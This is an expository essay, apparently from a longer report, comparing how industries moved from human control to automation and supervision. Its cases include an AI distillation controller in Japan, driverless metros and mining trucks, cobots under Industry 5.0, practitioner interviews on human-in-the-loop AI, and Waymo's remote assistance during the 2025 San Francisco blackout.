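Engineers at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, had repeatedly failed to automate two valves controlling a distillation column that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from liquids with similar boiling points. The operators had to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, and changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance. Conventional controllers could not manage this, so people set the valves by hand.

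The owner, now ENEOS Materials, began working with the equipment maker Yokogawa in August 2020 on an AI controller that learns by trial and error. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes three stages. The controller first practised on a simulation of the plant. Operators then typed its recommended valve settings into the control system, which kept them in the loop. In January 2022 the AI began moving the valves directly, and it ran the column for 35 days.

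During those 35 days, several operators called a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. Bainbridge had warned that supervisors would struggle to judge a computer's decisions. At Yokkaichi the operators became comfortable with the AI as they saw the results, and staff said they learned new techniques from watching it. The plant also had a separate safety system, and operators could switch the AI off and return to ordinary control, so misjudging the AI would have done much less harm.

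A revised version took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced the following March that the plant had formally adopted the system. The company reported that operation stayed stable through temperature changes of about 40°C and that holding the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. These figures come from the supplier and its customer, and cover one column that a willing team had chosen because it was hard to run. ENEOS Materials was also under pressure to proceed because its experienced operators were retiring.

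The change took just over a year from the first direct trial to formal adoption, even though this was a new kind of controller in a hazardous industry. Operators at the plant already supervised automatic loops and were used to leaving hundreds of things alone. They now had two more valves to leave alone, and nobody had to create a new occupation or negotiate a new wage list.

### Metros without staff on board

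Metros are the best available test of whether reliability alone explains the delay. Trains run on fixed tracks with no other traffic, a central computer can locate every train, and the technology has a long record. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations. A staff member in the cab closed the doors and pressed buttons to start the train, and was therefore in the loop for each departure and on the loop until the next stop.

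The metro industry grades train automation from 0 to 4, according to the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). At grade 0, a driver proceeds by sight, like a tram driver in traffic, and at grade 4, a train runs with no operating staff on board. The first grade 4 line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981. According to Rail UK, such lines took 29 years to reach a total of 500 km and another eight to double it. At the end of 2018, there were 64 lines in 42 cities, with 1,026 km of route (UITP, 2019). The total was 1,686 km in 2023, or 9% of the world's metro length, according to Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*.

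In 2018 the industry association UITP forecast that the total would triple by 2022 if all confirmed projects went to plan. By 2023 it had risen by only about two-thirds.

Existing lines are expensive to convert. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*, a study by a group of metro operators, covers the work involved, including platform doors, new staffing and new emergency plans. A driver can see a passenger on the track or lead people out of a smoke-filled tunnel. Without staff on board, the operator must use barriers or sensors to guard against people on the track and have staff nearby to lead evacuations. Paris converted its Line 1 without major disruption to traffic.

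Owners also have good reason to wait until trains and signals wear out, as factory owners did with steam engines. But this accounts for only part of the delay. Paris opened Line 14, the first fully automated high-capacity line, in 1998. If every metro had from then on replaced its equipment once every 35 years, converting each line as it did so, about 70% of the old network would have been automatic by 2023.

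New construction did not all go to unattended lines either. UITP put automated lines at 7% of metro infrastructure when they totalled just over 1,000 km, which implies a world network of about 14,700 km. The 2023 figures imply about 18,700 km. Shinde and Marinov's *Examining the Impact of Metro Expansion and Automation on Driver Resources* cites a total of 17,000 km at the end of 2020, which fits between the two. The network grew by roughly 4,000 km while unattended lines grew by 660 km, about a sixth as much. Because the percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from a tenth to a third. Some of the growth came from extending older lines, and an extension usually has to use the same trains and signals as the rest of the line.

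Cities were probably no longer waiting for proof that automated trains worked. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* treats that question as settled, and although the company makes its money running metros, the growing number of automated lines supports its view. Reliability can still be part of the explanation if the system includes platforms, tunnels and emergency plans as well as trains. An old station without platform doors is then a less reliable system than a new one with the same trains. But a city can make the system reliable whenever it is willing to pay for the doors and reorganise its staff, so reliability alone doesn't explain the timing of automation.

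### Driverless trucks in Western Australia

Mining companies had more control over their surroundings. Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in 2008 at an iron ore mine in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, and later began supervising them from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 km away. The trucks follow mapped routes using satellite positioning and stop when they detect an obstacle. Mine roads are private, so the company can require every other vehicle on them to carry equipment that transmits its position to the trucks.

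A truck that runs day and night needs about four drivers if each works 42 hours a week. The mine also has to fly those drivers in, house them and feed them, so replacing them saves an unusually large amount. Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a staffed one, and that loading and hauling cost around 15% less. The company may have started with the mines that suited the trucks best, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

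The work also changed for the people who remained. Controllers assign trucks and respond when one stops, while others update the digital map as the pit changes shape each day. Rio Tinto worked with a state training college on a standard qualification for this work, a certificate in autonomous operations, which it launched in 2019, eleven years after the first truck trial.

By early 2018 the company had attributed no injuries to its driverless trucks. Collisions did occur in the region. In one, in 2014, a driverless truck and a water cart driven by a person collided, and the state's mine safety regulator investigated. A fair comparison with ordinary trucks would need injuries per hour worked across the whole mine, including injuries to people who maintain the trucks or share the roads with them.

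### Unlit factories and Tesla's retreat

Some factories leave the lights off because nobody is working on the production floor. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run such a plant since 2001, where robots build other robots for up to 30 days without on-site supervision. In 2024 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing that it says can run around the clock in the dark. These plants make large numbers of standard products from parts that arrive in known positions, and a machine that jams can safely stop until someone comes. People still maintain the equipment and prepare it for new products.

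Tesla tried something similar with a new product and a new process. In early 2018 it was far short of its target of 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote that April that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated. The company removed a complicated system of conveyors and gave some tasks back to people. It reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June, partly by adding an assembly line in a large tent.

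Musk later described a robot meant to place fluffy mats on top of battery packs. It kept failing to pick them up. Engineers tested cars with and without the mats and found no difference in noise, so Tesla stopped fitting them. The company had automated the step before finding out whether it was necessary, which is easier to discover while people are still doing the work. Manufacturers now have options besides people and caged robots, including collaborative robots that share a workspace with people.

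### How the dates fit the explanations

The Northrop loom made up two-fifths or more of American looms within twenty years but about one in a hundred in Lancashire, so reliability alone cannot explain when employers adopted it. Differences in the cloth the two countries made account for some of that gap, but not for the plain looms in new Lancashire sheds whose cloth suited automatic weaving. Reliability explains decisions within a single firm much better. Toyoda abandoned its attachment and Tesla removed its conveyors because they did not work, while ENEOS Materials kept its controller because it did.

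The organisational explanation predicts that new sites will change before old ones, as happened with metros and, to some extent, with the weft fork. But a new building can house an old organisation, which may explain the apparent exception of Lancashire, where owners chose plain looms even for new sheds. Weavers brought their union agreements and the custom of four looms each with them. An existing organisation may also carry over to a new metro line whose operator already employs thousands of drivers.

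Both explanations understate the importance of the price of labour. Lowell's mills moved to three looms per weaver in a depression, Japanese mills bought automatic looms before night work ended, and Blackburn's mills installed them when weavers were scarce. In each case the owners had a new reason to get more cloth from each hour of a weaver's work. High wages and the cost of flying in drivers gave the Pilbara mines a similar reason to automate. Where labour was cheap and plentiful, as in Blackburn in 1930, a well-informed owner could reasonably decide not to buy a machine that worked.

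These comparisons cannot isolate any one cause, because owners chose when and where to automate. Owners tend to start where the site is easiest, the team most willing or the labour most expensive, which makes automation look quicker and more successful than it would be elsewhere. Failures are also less likely to become public. Kiichiro Toyoda described the 200 failed looms in an account of a project that eventually succeeded, and the Lancashire test survives because a trade journal printed the results. A supplier has little reason to publicise a chemical plant that switched its AI off after a month. The known cases therefore probably understate how long the change takes, because they exclude firms that tried and gave up.

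This record gives only limited support to the idea that removing people was a mistaken goal. If Lancashire was right to refuse the looms, it was because of their cost under local labour practices. Nobody showed that weavers on plain looms made better cloth. Tesla's retreat is more famous, but its robots were failing at their assigned tasks, so it is mainly evidence about reliability. The useless mats are a better argument for keeping people involved, at least until a company knows which steps of a new process it needs.

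## Industry 5.0 and what workers and engineers report

Tesla gave work back to people because its robots were failing. Through its Industry 5.0 programme, the European Commission wants manufacturers to keep people at the centre of production even when the robots work. The programme has so far produced more frameworks than results, so the factories that follow its advice offer little evidence yet that removing people was a mistaken goal. Most of the evidence on how people work with the new machines comes from surveys, interviews and a few small trials.

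### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Industry 5.0* (2021), a policy brief by three of its officials, presents the programme as an addition to Industry 4.0. German planners first used that term in 2011 for factories that run on connected sensors, data and AI. According to the officials, its followers gradually neglected its social and environmental aims and concentrated on efficiency. The officials want industry to keep the technology but also be human-centric, sustainable and resilient (able to keep producing through a crisis such as a pandemic).

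To the Commission, a human-centric employer starts with workers' needs and adapts technology to them. Under the brief, employers should treat workers as an investment, involve them closely in designing and introducing robots and AI, and give mental health the same weight as physical health. New technology must not infringe workers' privacy, autonomy or dignity. Workers should also be able to have an algorithm's decisions explained and to report decisions that undermine their dignity.

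None of this requires a person to approve what a machine does. The officials favour automating dangerous and strenuous work, citing the 3.3 million non-fatal accidents and more than 3,500 deaths at work in the European Union in 2017. A chemical plant could let its vent valve open automatically and still be human-centric, provided operators had helped design the alarms and been trained to step in. Making an operator approve openings all day, at a pace set by the computer, would keep a human in the loop but could easily fail the Commission's test.

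The brief offers little evidence that its advice works. The officials drew on existing policy, EU research projects and two online workshops with research organisations and funding agencies. Their main workplace example is Factory2Fit, a project in which workers tried out ideas in a virtual factory and received personal feedback on their achievements and well-being. The officials reported positive first results for productivity and well-being but gave no figures. They also conceded that firms investing in Industry 5.0 could temporarily fall behind competitors that did not.

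### Sharing a space with a robot

Conventional industrial robots usually work inside cages, away from people. A collaborative robot, or cobot, has sensors and force limits that let it work near people without a fence. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, distinguishes three ways for robots and people to work near each other. A robot and a worker *coexist* if they share a space but no task. They *cooperate* if they have a common goal but separate tasks, as when the robot sets out parts for an assembler. They *collaborate* if they divide the steps of one task, such as lifting a heavy part together and moving it into position.

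Engineers have four methods of keeping the worker safe, which they can combine.

| Method | What the robot does when a worker is close |
|---|---|
| Monitored standstill | It stops, with its power still on, and stays still until the worker leaves. |
| Hand guiding | It moves only while the worker steers it, and stops when the worker lets go. |
| Speed and separation monitoring | It keeps moving, but slows, turns aside or stops if the worker gets too near. |
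| Power and force limiting | It may touch the worker, but stops before the force becomes harmful. |

The third method makes close work difficult. Suppose a worker and a robot arm move towards each other, the worker at 1.6 metres per second and the arm at 1 metre per second, and the system needs half a second to detect the worker and stop the arm. If the arm keeps its full speed until the end of that half-second, the gap shrinks by 1.3 metres. Allowing 10 centimetres for measurement error, the system has to begin responding when the worker is 1.4 metres away. Slowing the arm to a quarter of its speed reduces this distance only to about 1 metre, which is still too far for the two to handle the same part. Closer work requires one of the other methods, and under power and force limiting the robot must be slow, light and padded.

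The term "cobot" refers to how near a robot works to people and gives little indication of who has authority over it. Only hand guiding puts the worker in the loop for each movement. With the other methods, the robot runs its program and reacts to the position of the worker's body, regardless of what the worker has decided. Every collaborative workplace must have an emergency stop, which nominally puts the worker on the loop, but someone busy fitting parts may not be watching the robot.

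### How often people and cobots collaborate

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, reports in *How robots work alongside humans* that cobots made up 10.5% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023. In a 2024 survey of European working conditions cited by EU-OSHA, 10% of respondents in industry reported using cobots at their workplace.

Most of these robots work near people without sharing a task. The federation's infographic *What are cobots?* says that in most current applications, the robot and the worker either have separate areas without a fence or take turns in the same area. *Collaborative Robotics*, which combines a literature review with a survey of practitioners, also found that only a limited number of applications were truly collaborative. The only percentage available is an undated estimate by Darius Wilke of the robot maker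 Rethink Robotics, who told Elektroniknet that about 15% of new cobot installations were truly collaborative. If that share still held in 2023, fewer than 2% of all new industrial robots would have shared a task with a worker.

Wilke said that companies more often bought cobots because they were cheap enough to automate jobs that had not been worth automating before. Close collaboration also costs more to set up. Experts told Fraunhofer IPA, a German manufacturing research institute, that in large companies safety compliance can take more than 20% of the engineering effort for a robot without a fence. The robotics federation, by contrast, advertises that cobots usually need no additional safety measures. Both claims may be right if most of the expense is in proving that an installation is safe.

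Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2020), in *Success factors for introducing industrial human-robot interaction in practice*, considered it unclear which factors helped or hindered companies in introducing cobots, which remained rare despite their fairly low cost. They were probably rare partly because cobots have to move slowly to work safely near people. A robot two metres from the nearest person can move faster, and a manager may choose that arrangement simply because it produces more.

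### Effects on output, strain and jobs

In a survey of 2,174 professionals in eight European countries, 89% of companies with cobots reported measurable improvements in output, according to Industrial News' *European workers embrace automation as cobot optimism rises*. That figure counts any gain, whether 1% or 50%. It also leaves out companies that gave up cobots, and is based on people's judgments of their own firm's investment.

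The evidence on physical strain is more precise but much narrower. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) describes a study in which Menanno and colleagues filmed an operator at work, used the recording to identify the riskiest tasks and reassigned them to a cobot. Ergonomic stress fell by 13%. The study followed only one operator and doesn't show whether the benefit would last if the employer then raised the pace of work.

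The less favourable findings concern the pace of work. Riso and Adascalitei (2024), in *Human–robot interaction*, a report for the EU agency Eurofound, compared survey data with case studies of workplaces that had introduced advanced robots. In the survey, which EU-OSHA ran in 2022, people who worked with robots tended to report more intense work, more surveillance, less autonomy and a worse social environment. EU-OSHA adds that they more often worked alone. Employers with fast, closely monitored production may be the most likely to buy robots, so the survey cannot show that the robots caused these problems.

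Riso and Adascalitei attribute the harm in the case studies to organisational factors and management choices, which suggests that managers had more to do with it than the machines. For example, if a cobot saves an assembler ten seconds on each part, the employer can allow ten seconds of rest or raise the hourly target. The robot is the same in either case, but only an assembler with a higher target would report in a survey that the work had become more intense.

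Most of the workplaces required no special qualifications for working with the robots, but some, especially in manufacturing, needed new digital and analytical skills. Riso and Adascalitei describe earlier research as ambiguous and contradictory on whether such technology deskills workers. They also observe that employers assessed the physical risks of robots but tended to overlook the psychological ones.

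These reports concern workers' control over their own work, which the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" leave out. An assembler who presses a button before every movement of a robot has authority over the robot, but has very little over their own work if the robot is ready again four seconds later and a screen displays how long they took to respond.

### Automation that responds to the worker

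Adaptive automation moves tasks between a person and a machine according to the person's state. Suppose an assembler and a cobot both fit heavy parts. Sensors record the assembler's heart rate and posture, and a model estimates fatigue from them. When the estimate passes a limit, a scheduling program assigns the heavy parts to the cobot until the assembler has rested. In a control room, a similar program could return tasks to an operator who has had too little to do, which might slow the loss of skill and attention that Bainbridge described.

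Pereira and colleagues report that the European Commission's *Industrial Technologies Roadmap on Human-Centric Research and Innovation for the manufacturing sector* (2024) treats adaptive automation as a key technology for Industry 5.0. They searched five databases for peer-reviewed work published since 2018 and selected 39 core papers. They found no validated system in any plant that measured workers' condition in real time, changed the schedule in response and let workers influence the result. Their search terms described almost exactly this kind of system, so they would probably have found one if anybody had published it. They did not look at proprietary systems, which companies may be running without publicity.

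Researchers have built parts of the system separately. In the main plant trial that the survey describes, 43 manufacturing workers wore sensors for heart activity, skin temperature and movement, and a model continuously predicted their physical fatigue. A dashboard displayed the fatigue score but could not change workers' tasks in response. Another platform collects data on workers and production for managers to analyse afterwards. One experimental robot changes its behaviour when a worker's mental load rises, but it cannot change the schedule. One controller reorganises the workflow and lets people override it, but it has data only on the machines and the workpieces.

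Scheduling researchers usually assume a standard fatigue curve instead of measuring workers' fatigue. They might assume, for example, that every worker slows down after five hours, whether that worker slept badly or has just returned from holiday.

Measurement is also difficult. The model in the 43-worker trial became much less accurate when researchers trained it on one demographic group and applied it to another. Mental load is harder to measure than physical fatigue because sensors that record brain activity pick up interference whenever the wearer moves, and questionnaires interrupt the work. Pereira and colleagues consider sensing mature enough for use in operations. That seems optimistic, since they also report that most tests of camera-based systems took place under controlled conditions, without the bad light and blocked views of a real factory.

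Even a fairly accurate sensor would often flag workers who are not tired. If one worker in ten is tired at any moment, a sensor that detects 90% of tired workers and correctly clears 90% of the others would flag 18 of every 100 workers, nine who are tired and nine who are not. Half of the changes made to flagged workers' tasks would then be unnecessary. Workers would therefore need some way to refuse a change, which again raises the choice between approval and veto, this time over their own tasks.

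### The privacy objection

A system that shifts heavy parts to a robot when an assembler tires also records how quickly they tire. An employer could use that record when deciding whom to promote or dismiss. Pereira and colleagues warn that monitoring workers' bodies without transparency can cause serious distrust over privacy and job security. They also note that European rules treat such data as sensitive.

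Some technical improvements strengthen the objection. Researchers increasingly prefer cameras to wearable sensors and call cameras non-intrusive because nobody has to put anything on. But cameras film everyone who walks past, and workers can't take them off as they could a wristband. Correcting the errors between demographic groups would probably require the employer to collect more personal information, such as age and health.

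The Commission's brief forbids putting privacy at risk at any stage, but also suggests that wearable devices could alert workers and their doctors to critical health conditions. Whether these positions are compatible depends on details the brief does not give, especially whether the employer can see the data.

Pereira and colleagues propose that employers consult workers before installing such a system and let them override a change before it takes effect. They want field trials to test whether these safeguards protect autonomy. Consultation could determine what the system records, but an override comes too late to protect privacy because the system has already taken the measurements.

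Many jobs allow a simpler design than heart monitoring. For example, an assembler could press a button to pass the next heavy part to the cobot. Sensors might still prevent injuries that the button would not, because some people will fail to notice that they are tired or will avoid the button for fear of looking weak. A trial comparing the two would show how much protection the extra surveillance provides.

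### Eighteen practitioners on where the human belongs

Engineers who build and introduce automatic systems tend to talk about authority over the machine. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, most of them software architects and technical leads. They worked in telecommunications, defence, cars, energy, banking, government and software services, and all were using generative AI to develop software or building it into products. The researchers chose them for variety and found some through their own contacts, so the interviews can show how experienced people reason about authority but not how common each view is in industry. No shop-floor workers took part.

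Nearly all agreed that keeping a human in the loop was the current default. Many expected to move to human-on-the-loop control later, but few had done so. A consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies said that people should always be in the loop at the start, and that the company can "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows.

Customers had asked this consultant for a vehicle that would carry out a whole mission at the press of a button. The consultant broke that request into about 250 parts, each needing serious attention. Engineers once extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. During a trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off stopped it. The consultant blamed the skipped tests rather than the autonomy.

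This account fits the reliability explanation well, and so does that of an architect working on driver assistance. The target was one failure per 100 million hours, and the architect said the industry did not yet have the methods to demonstrate it. By the same arithmetic as in the valve example, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the target, which would take a fleet of 100,000 cars driving an hour a day more than eight years. New software releases would arrive long before then, so the architect's answer was to plan to collect evidence across several releases instead of judging each one separately.

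Other participants described limits set by law or company policy. An architect of defence surveillance systems said that national law, rather than the technology, was the binding limit because it requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The architect expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict. At a retail bank, company policy required a human in the loop for every AI system. The bank's engineering lead acknowledged that this held the technology back but regarded it as a deliberate trade-off for lower risk.

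Organisations can move people into a supervisory role too early. At a national government's digital service, AI agents helped to write requirements, code and tests while people largely oversaw them. About 94% of the development staff used generative AI every day, but the organisation was still writing its policies for it. Bosch and colleagues treat this as a dangerous mismatch between the authority of the AI and the organisation's ability to check it.

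Several participants worried about the people who would check AI's work. AI was producing code faster than anyone could review it. The bank's engineering lead saw employees who handed their core thinking over to AI lose the ability to judge its output, much as Bainbridge's operators lost their manual skill. Another participant feared that senior engineers would gain from AI while juniors, who could not yet tell good output from bad, fell behind. If that happened, a company would eventually run short of people able to supervise AI.

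The interviews record expectations, and people who plan to release the human "once confidence grows" may keep postponing it. At the Japanese chemical plant in Yokkaichi, operators grew comfortable with the AI controller partly by watching it work. But a team can become more confident in a machine that has not become more reliable, or remain wary of one that has.

### A survey on software that adjusts itself

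An earlier survey gives a more direct reason for preferring supervision. Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration while it runs, for example by adding servers when a website becomes busy. Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*, used answers from 113 practitioners, two-thirds of whom had at least nine years' experience. They concluded that people in industry should supervise the system rather than take part in every adaptation, because they would otherwise become a bottleneck. They also concluded that supervision would make the system trustworthy and prevent people from misusing it or refusing to use it.

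"Bottleneck" here means a limit on throughput, which is an understandable concern for software that may need to adapt within seconds. It is less clear how many practitioners held this view, because Weyns and colleagues give no count for it and their tables have no category for human-on-the-loop control. Twenty people at a research symposium turned the survey answers into guidelines over a day of group sessions, so the wording is partly theirs.

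In the tables, 14 of the 69 difficulties that the researchers coded from practitioners' answers concerned people and processes, mostly a lack of skills or experience. The other 55 were technical, such as tuning the software, designing it reliably or coping with unexpected conditions while it ran. If these answers are a fair guide, the slow change of roles is an obstacle in this field but not the main one. However, software engineers may notice technical problems more readily than organisational ones, and managers or operators might have given a different list.

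### The case against Industry 5.0

The harshest criticism of the programme is that "human-centric" has no definite meaning. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, calls the concept "operationally vacuous" because it expresses a value without giving a firm anything to measure. Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on AI and work, including 76 on Industry 5.0. Of the Industry 5.0 papers, 54 proposed conceptual frameworks and only 8 developed measurement scales. None of those scales linked a measure of how human-centric a firm was to its productivity. Across all 120 papers, 87 covered psychological and social effects on workers, but only 14 addressed who has the authority to decide and only 4 addressed how firms divide tasks between people and AI, the two questions that matter most for choosing between approval and supervision.

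Literature reviews on the subject are plentiful by comparison. Barata and Kayser's *Industry 5.0* examines 32 of them. Research on trust in robots, which matters to anyone who works beside one, also defines trust loosely. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) examines 34 studies, of which 10 never defined trust and only 4 were case studies.

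The Commission's measurement work is at an early stage. It has funded research into what drives progress towards Industry 5.0, and in February 2025 it reported a first test of its *Prototype I5.0 learning and assessment tool*. According to the Commission's *Industry 5.0* web page, the programme's network had more than 350 members by 2026, and the prototype was shown at a network meeting that March. A pilot study had also looked for suitable indicators and tested them in two industries. The number of members shows that the idea is popular among officials, companies and researchers, but not whether it has improved anyone's job.

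Espinal Maya offers a replacement, which starts from a simple model. The gain in workers' productivity from AI is

φ(*D*, *W*) = φ₀(*D*) × *g*(*W*, *H*)

where *D* is the amount of AI the firm uses, *W* is the design of the workplace, and *H* is the workforce's capacity for the kind of thinking that AI can assist. If the AI alone would multiply output by 1.2, a good design with *g* = 1.1 raises that to 1.32, and a bad one with *g* = 0.9 lowers it to 1.08. The model assumes that better design is worth more where *H* is higher. Human-centric design then maximises profit only if enough of the workforce's thinking is of the kind that AI can assist. Firms also invest too little in it, because trained workers can leave for a competitor and the public bears part of the cost of damaged health.

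The model gives a clear reason for delay, but the evidence for it is weak. Espinal Maya cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support staff 14% more productive on average and novices 34% more productive. In another, consultants who used GPT-4, a model from 2023, did better on tasks within its abilities and 19 percentage points worse on a task outside them. Both studies measured differences between workers or tasks, not between firms that gave workers different authority over the same tool. Data from 6,799 Colombian manufacturers link better management to more innovation. That link is consistent with the model, but the data do not measure how people and AI share decisions. Nobody has yet validated Espinal Maya's 36-question index in the field.

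Under Espinal Maya's new definition, a workplace is human-centric if every part of its design adds to the productivity that workers gain from AI. The Commission, by contrast, wanted industry to pursue workers' well-being as an aim beyond profit. A policy that made workers healthier but slightly reduced output would fit the Commission's aim but not meet this definition.

Parts of the programme are still defensible despite this criticism. A policy vision can reasonably come before the evidence, since one of its purposes is to direct research money. Some of the programme's advice also has outside support. The composite coal teams that Trist and colleagues studied had far more say over their work than the conventional groups, and they produced more and were absent less. But this evidence covers one way of organising work in one industry, and it did not come from the Commission's work.

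### Approval or better supervision

None of these surveys, trials or interviews compares firms that removed people from a working process with firms that kept them, so they cannot directly test the mistaken-goal explanation. They offer only indirect evidence about which kinds of human involvement are useful.

The best support comes from the introduction of new machines, where Riso and Adascalitei found that employers often needed workers' help to adapt a robotic system to the workplace. Hollnagel and Dekker described the same gap between the job a designer imagines and the real one in the operating theatre. The gap will reopen whenever the product, the layout or the software changes, and a firm that had dismissed everyone who knew the job would then have to pay outsiders to learn it.

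There is much less support for having people approve a machine's routine actions. The practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed mostly saw approval as a temporary stage, those surveyed by Weyns and colleagues saw it as a bottleneck, and the Commission never asked for it. De Souza and colleagues mention a view from lean manufacturing, based on jidoka, that having a person supervise an automatic machine is a sign of poor maintenance and work organisation. On that view, a machine that can stop itself should not need a person to watch it or approve its every movement, and that person's time is better spent on other work.

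The evidence therefore favours better-designed supervision over keeping people in the loop for each action, though it is limited on both sides. It also suggests that the design has to cover the worker's job as well as the machine's controls. An employer could let the robots run without anyone approving each action, give the assemblers a say in the pace and the division of tasks, and pay them for the hours they spend working out why a robot stopped.

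## Robotaxis and coding agents in use

Robotaxis and coding agents now work on a large scale with nobody approving most of their actions. Unlike a factory robot, which can usually wait after it stops until someone walks over to it, a stopped robotaxi may be blocking an ambulance, and the person who could help may be on another continent. Coding agents can also run into trouble while the programmer who set them to work is asleep. Robotaxi companies publish little about how often people help their cars, although some of the failures have been very public. There are much more detailed records of users giving up approval of coding agents' actions, but most of the published figures come from one company.

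### How remote assistance works

Suppose a removal van is blocking a driverless taxi's lane. The car stops and sends a request and its camera images to a support centre. A program passes the request to an available assistant with the right training, who looks at the scene and suggests a path around the van. The car checks the path against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, rejects it or waits. The industry calls this remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes.

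Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided more than 400,000 rides a week in early 2026. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants do not continuously watch any car but respond when a car requests help. Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies in February 2026 as part of an investigation, and their replies give more detail. The published file opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a developer of driverless trucks, and includes a longer letter from Waymo.

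Remote assistance fits neither the in-the-loop nor the on-the-loop label. The person suggests and the computer decides, which reverses the lower levels of the Sheridan and Verplank scale. Nobody supervises ordinary driving, so nobody is on the loop then. Zoox's letter to Markey describes its staff as not "in the loop" until a car asks for help, and even then the car has the final say. But if a car will not move until someone answers, it depends on a person just as it would under an approval rule.

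### Why 43 cars per assistant is not a workload

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. This ratio differs from fan-out, the number of cars one person can supervise.

Waymo's 3,000 cars include those that are parked, charging or under repair. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or an average of 23,800 miles in total each hour. If a working car covers 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars were on the road at once, or 23 for each of the 70 assistants. Those 70 include a team that deals with collisions, the police and towing. Assistants are not responsible for particular cars, but take requests from a shared pool and usually spend a few seconds on each.

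The ratio also doesn't show how busy the assistants are. The fleet drives about 340 miles an hour for each assistant on duty. If a request takes 30 seconds and assistants should be busy no more than 70% of the time, each can answer 84 requests an hour, or about one for every four miles driven. If the cars requested help only once every 400 miles, the assistants would be busy less than 1% of the time. Two fleets with the same ratio of cars to staff could therefore differ a hundredfold in how often they need help.

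Even the number of requests would be hard to interpret. Waymo says in its letter that a car may request advice when it could confidently proceed without any, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. It would be more useful to know how often a car could not continue until a person replied.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get remote help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility wrote that companies measure these sessions differently, so the numbers could be misleading. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter.

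Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but only about 6% did by 2026. It gave no totals, so these shares don't show whether the number of remote interactions rose or fell. The total would have fallen by nearly 90% if all other kinds of request had stayed level, but risen fifteenfold if requests about obstacles had. Motional attributes the change to better lane changing and avoidance, which makes a fall more likely but doesn't show how large it was.

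The companies were more open about what their staff can do.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay in transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one the car proposes | 100–140 milliseconds |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back |
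| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |

May Mobility and Motional come closest to an approval rule, since their cars propose a plan that a person can approve. Tesla comes closest to remote driving, although its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had never used it outside training.

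Markey's report emphasised transmission delays and Waymo's overseas staff. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Their signals take an extra tenth of a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 1.3 metres. That could matter a great deal to someone steering remotely, and the report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It matters less when the car is stationary or checks the advice against its own sensors, though a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Waiting for a person to read and answer the request usually takes longer than transmission. Waymo puts the average at "a matter of seconds", but that figure doesn't show how long the wait is when many cars request help at once.

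### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they are making the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up. The delayed answers added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service in the area.

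*SB 1246* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, reports that the fleet stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the number of cars may have been much lower because one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

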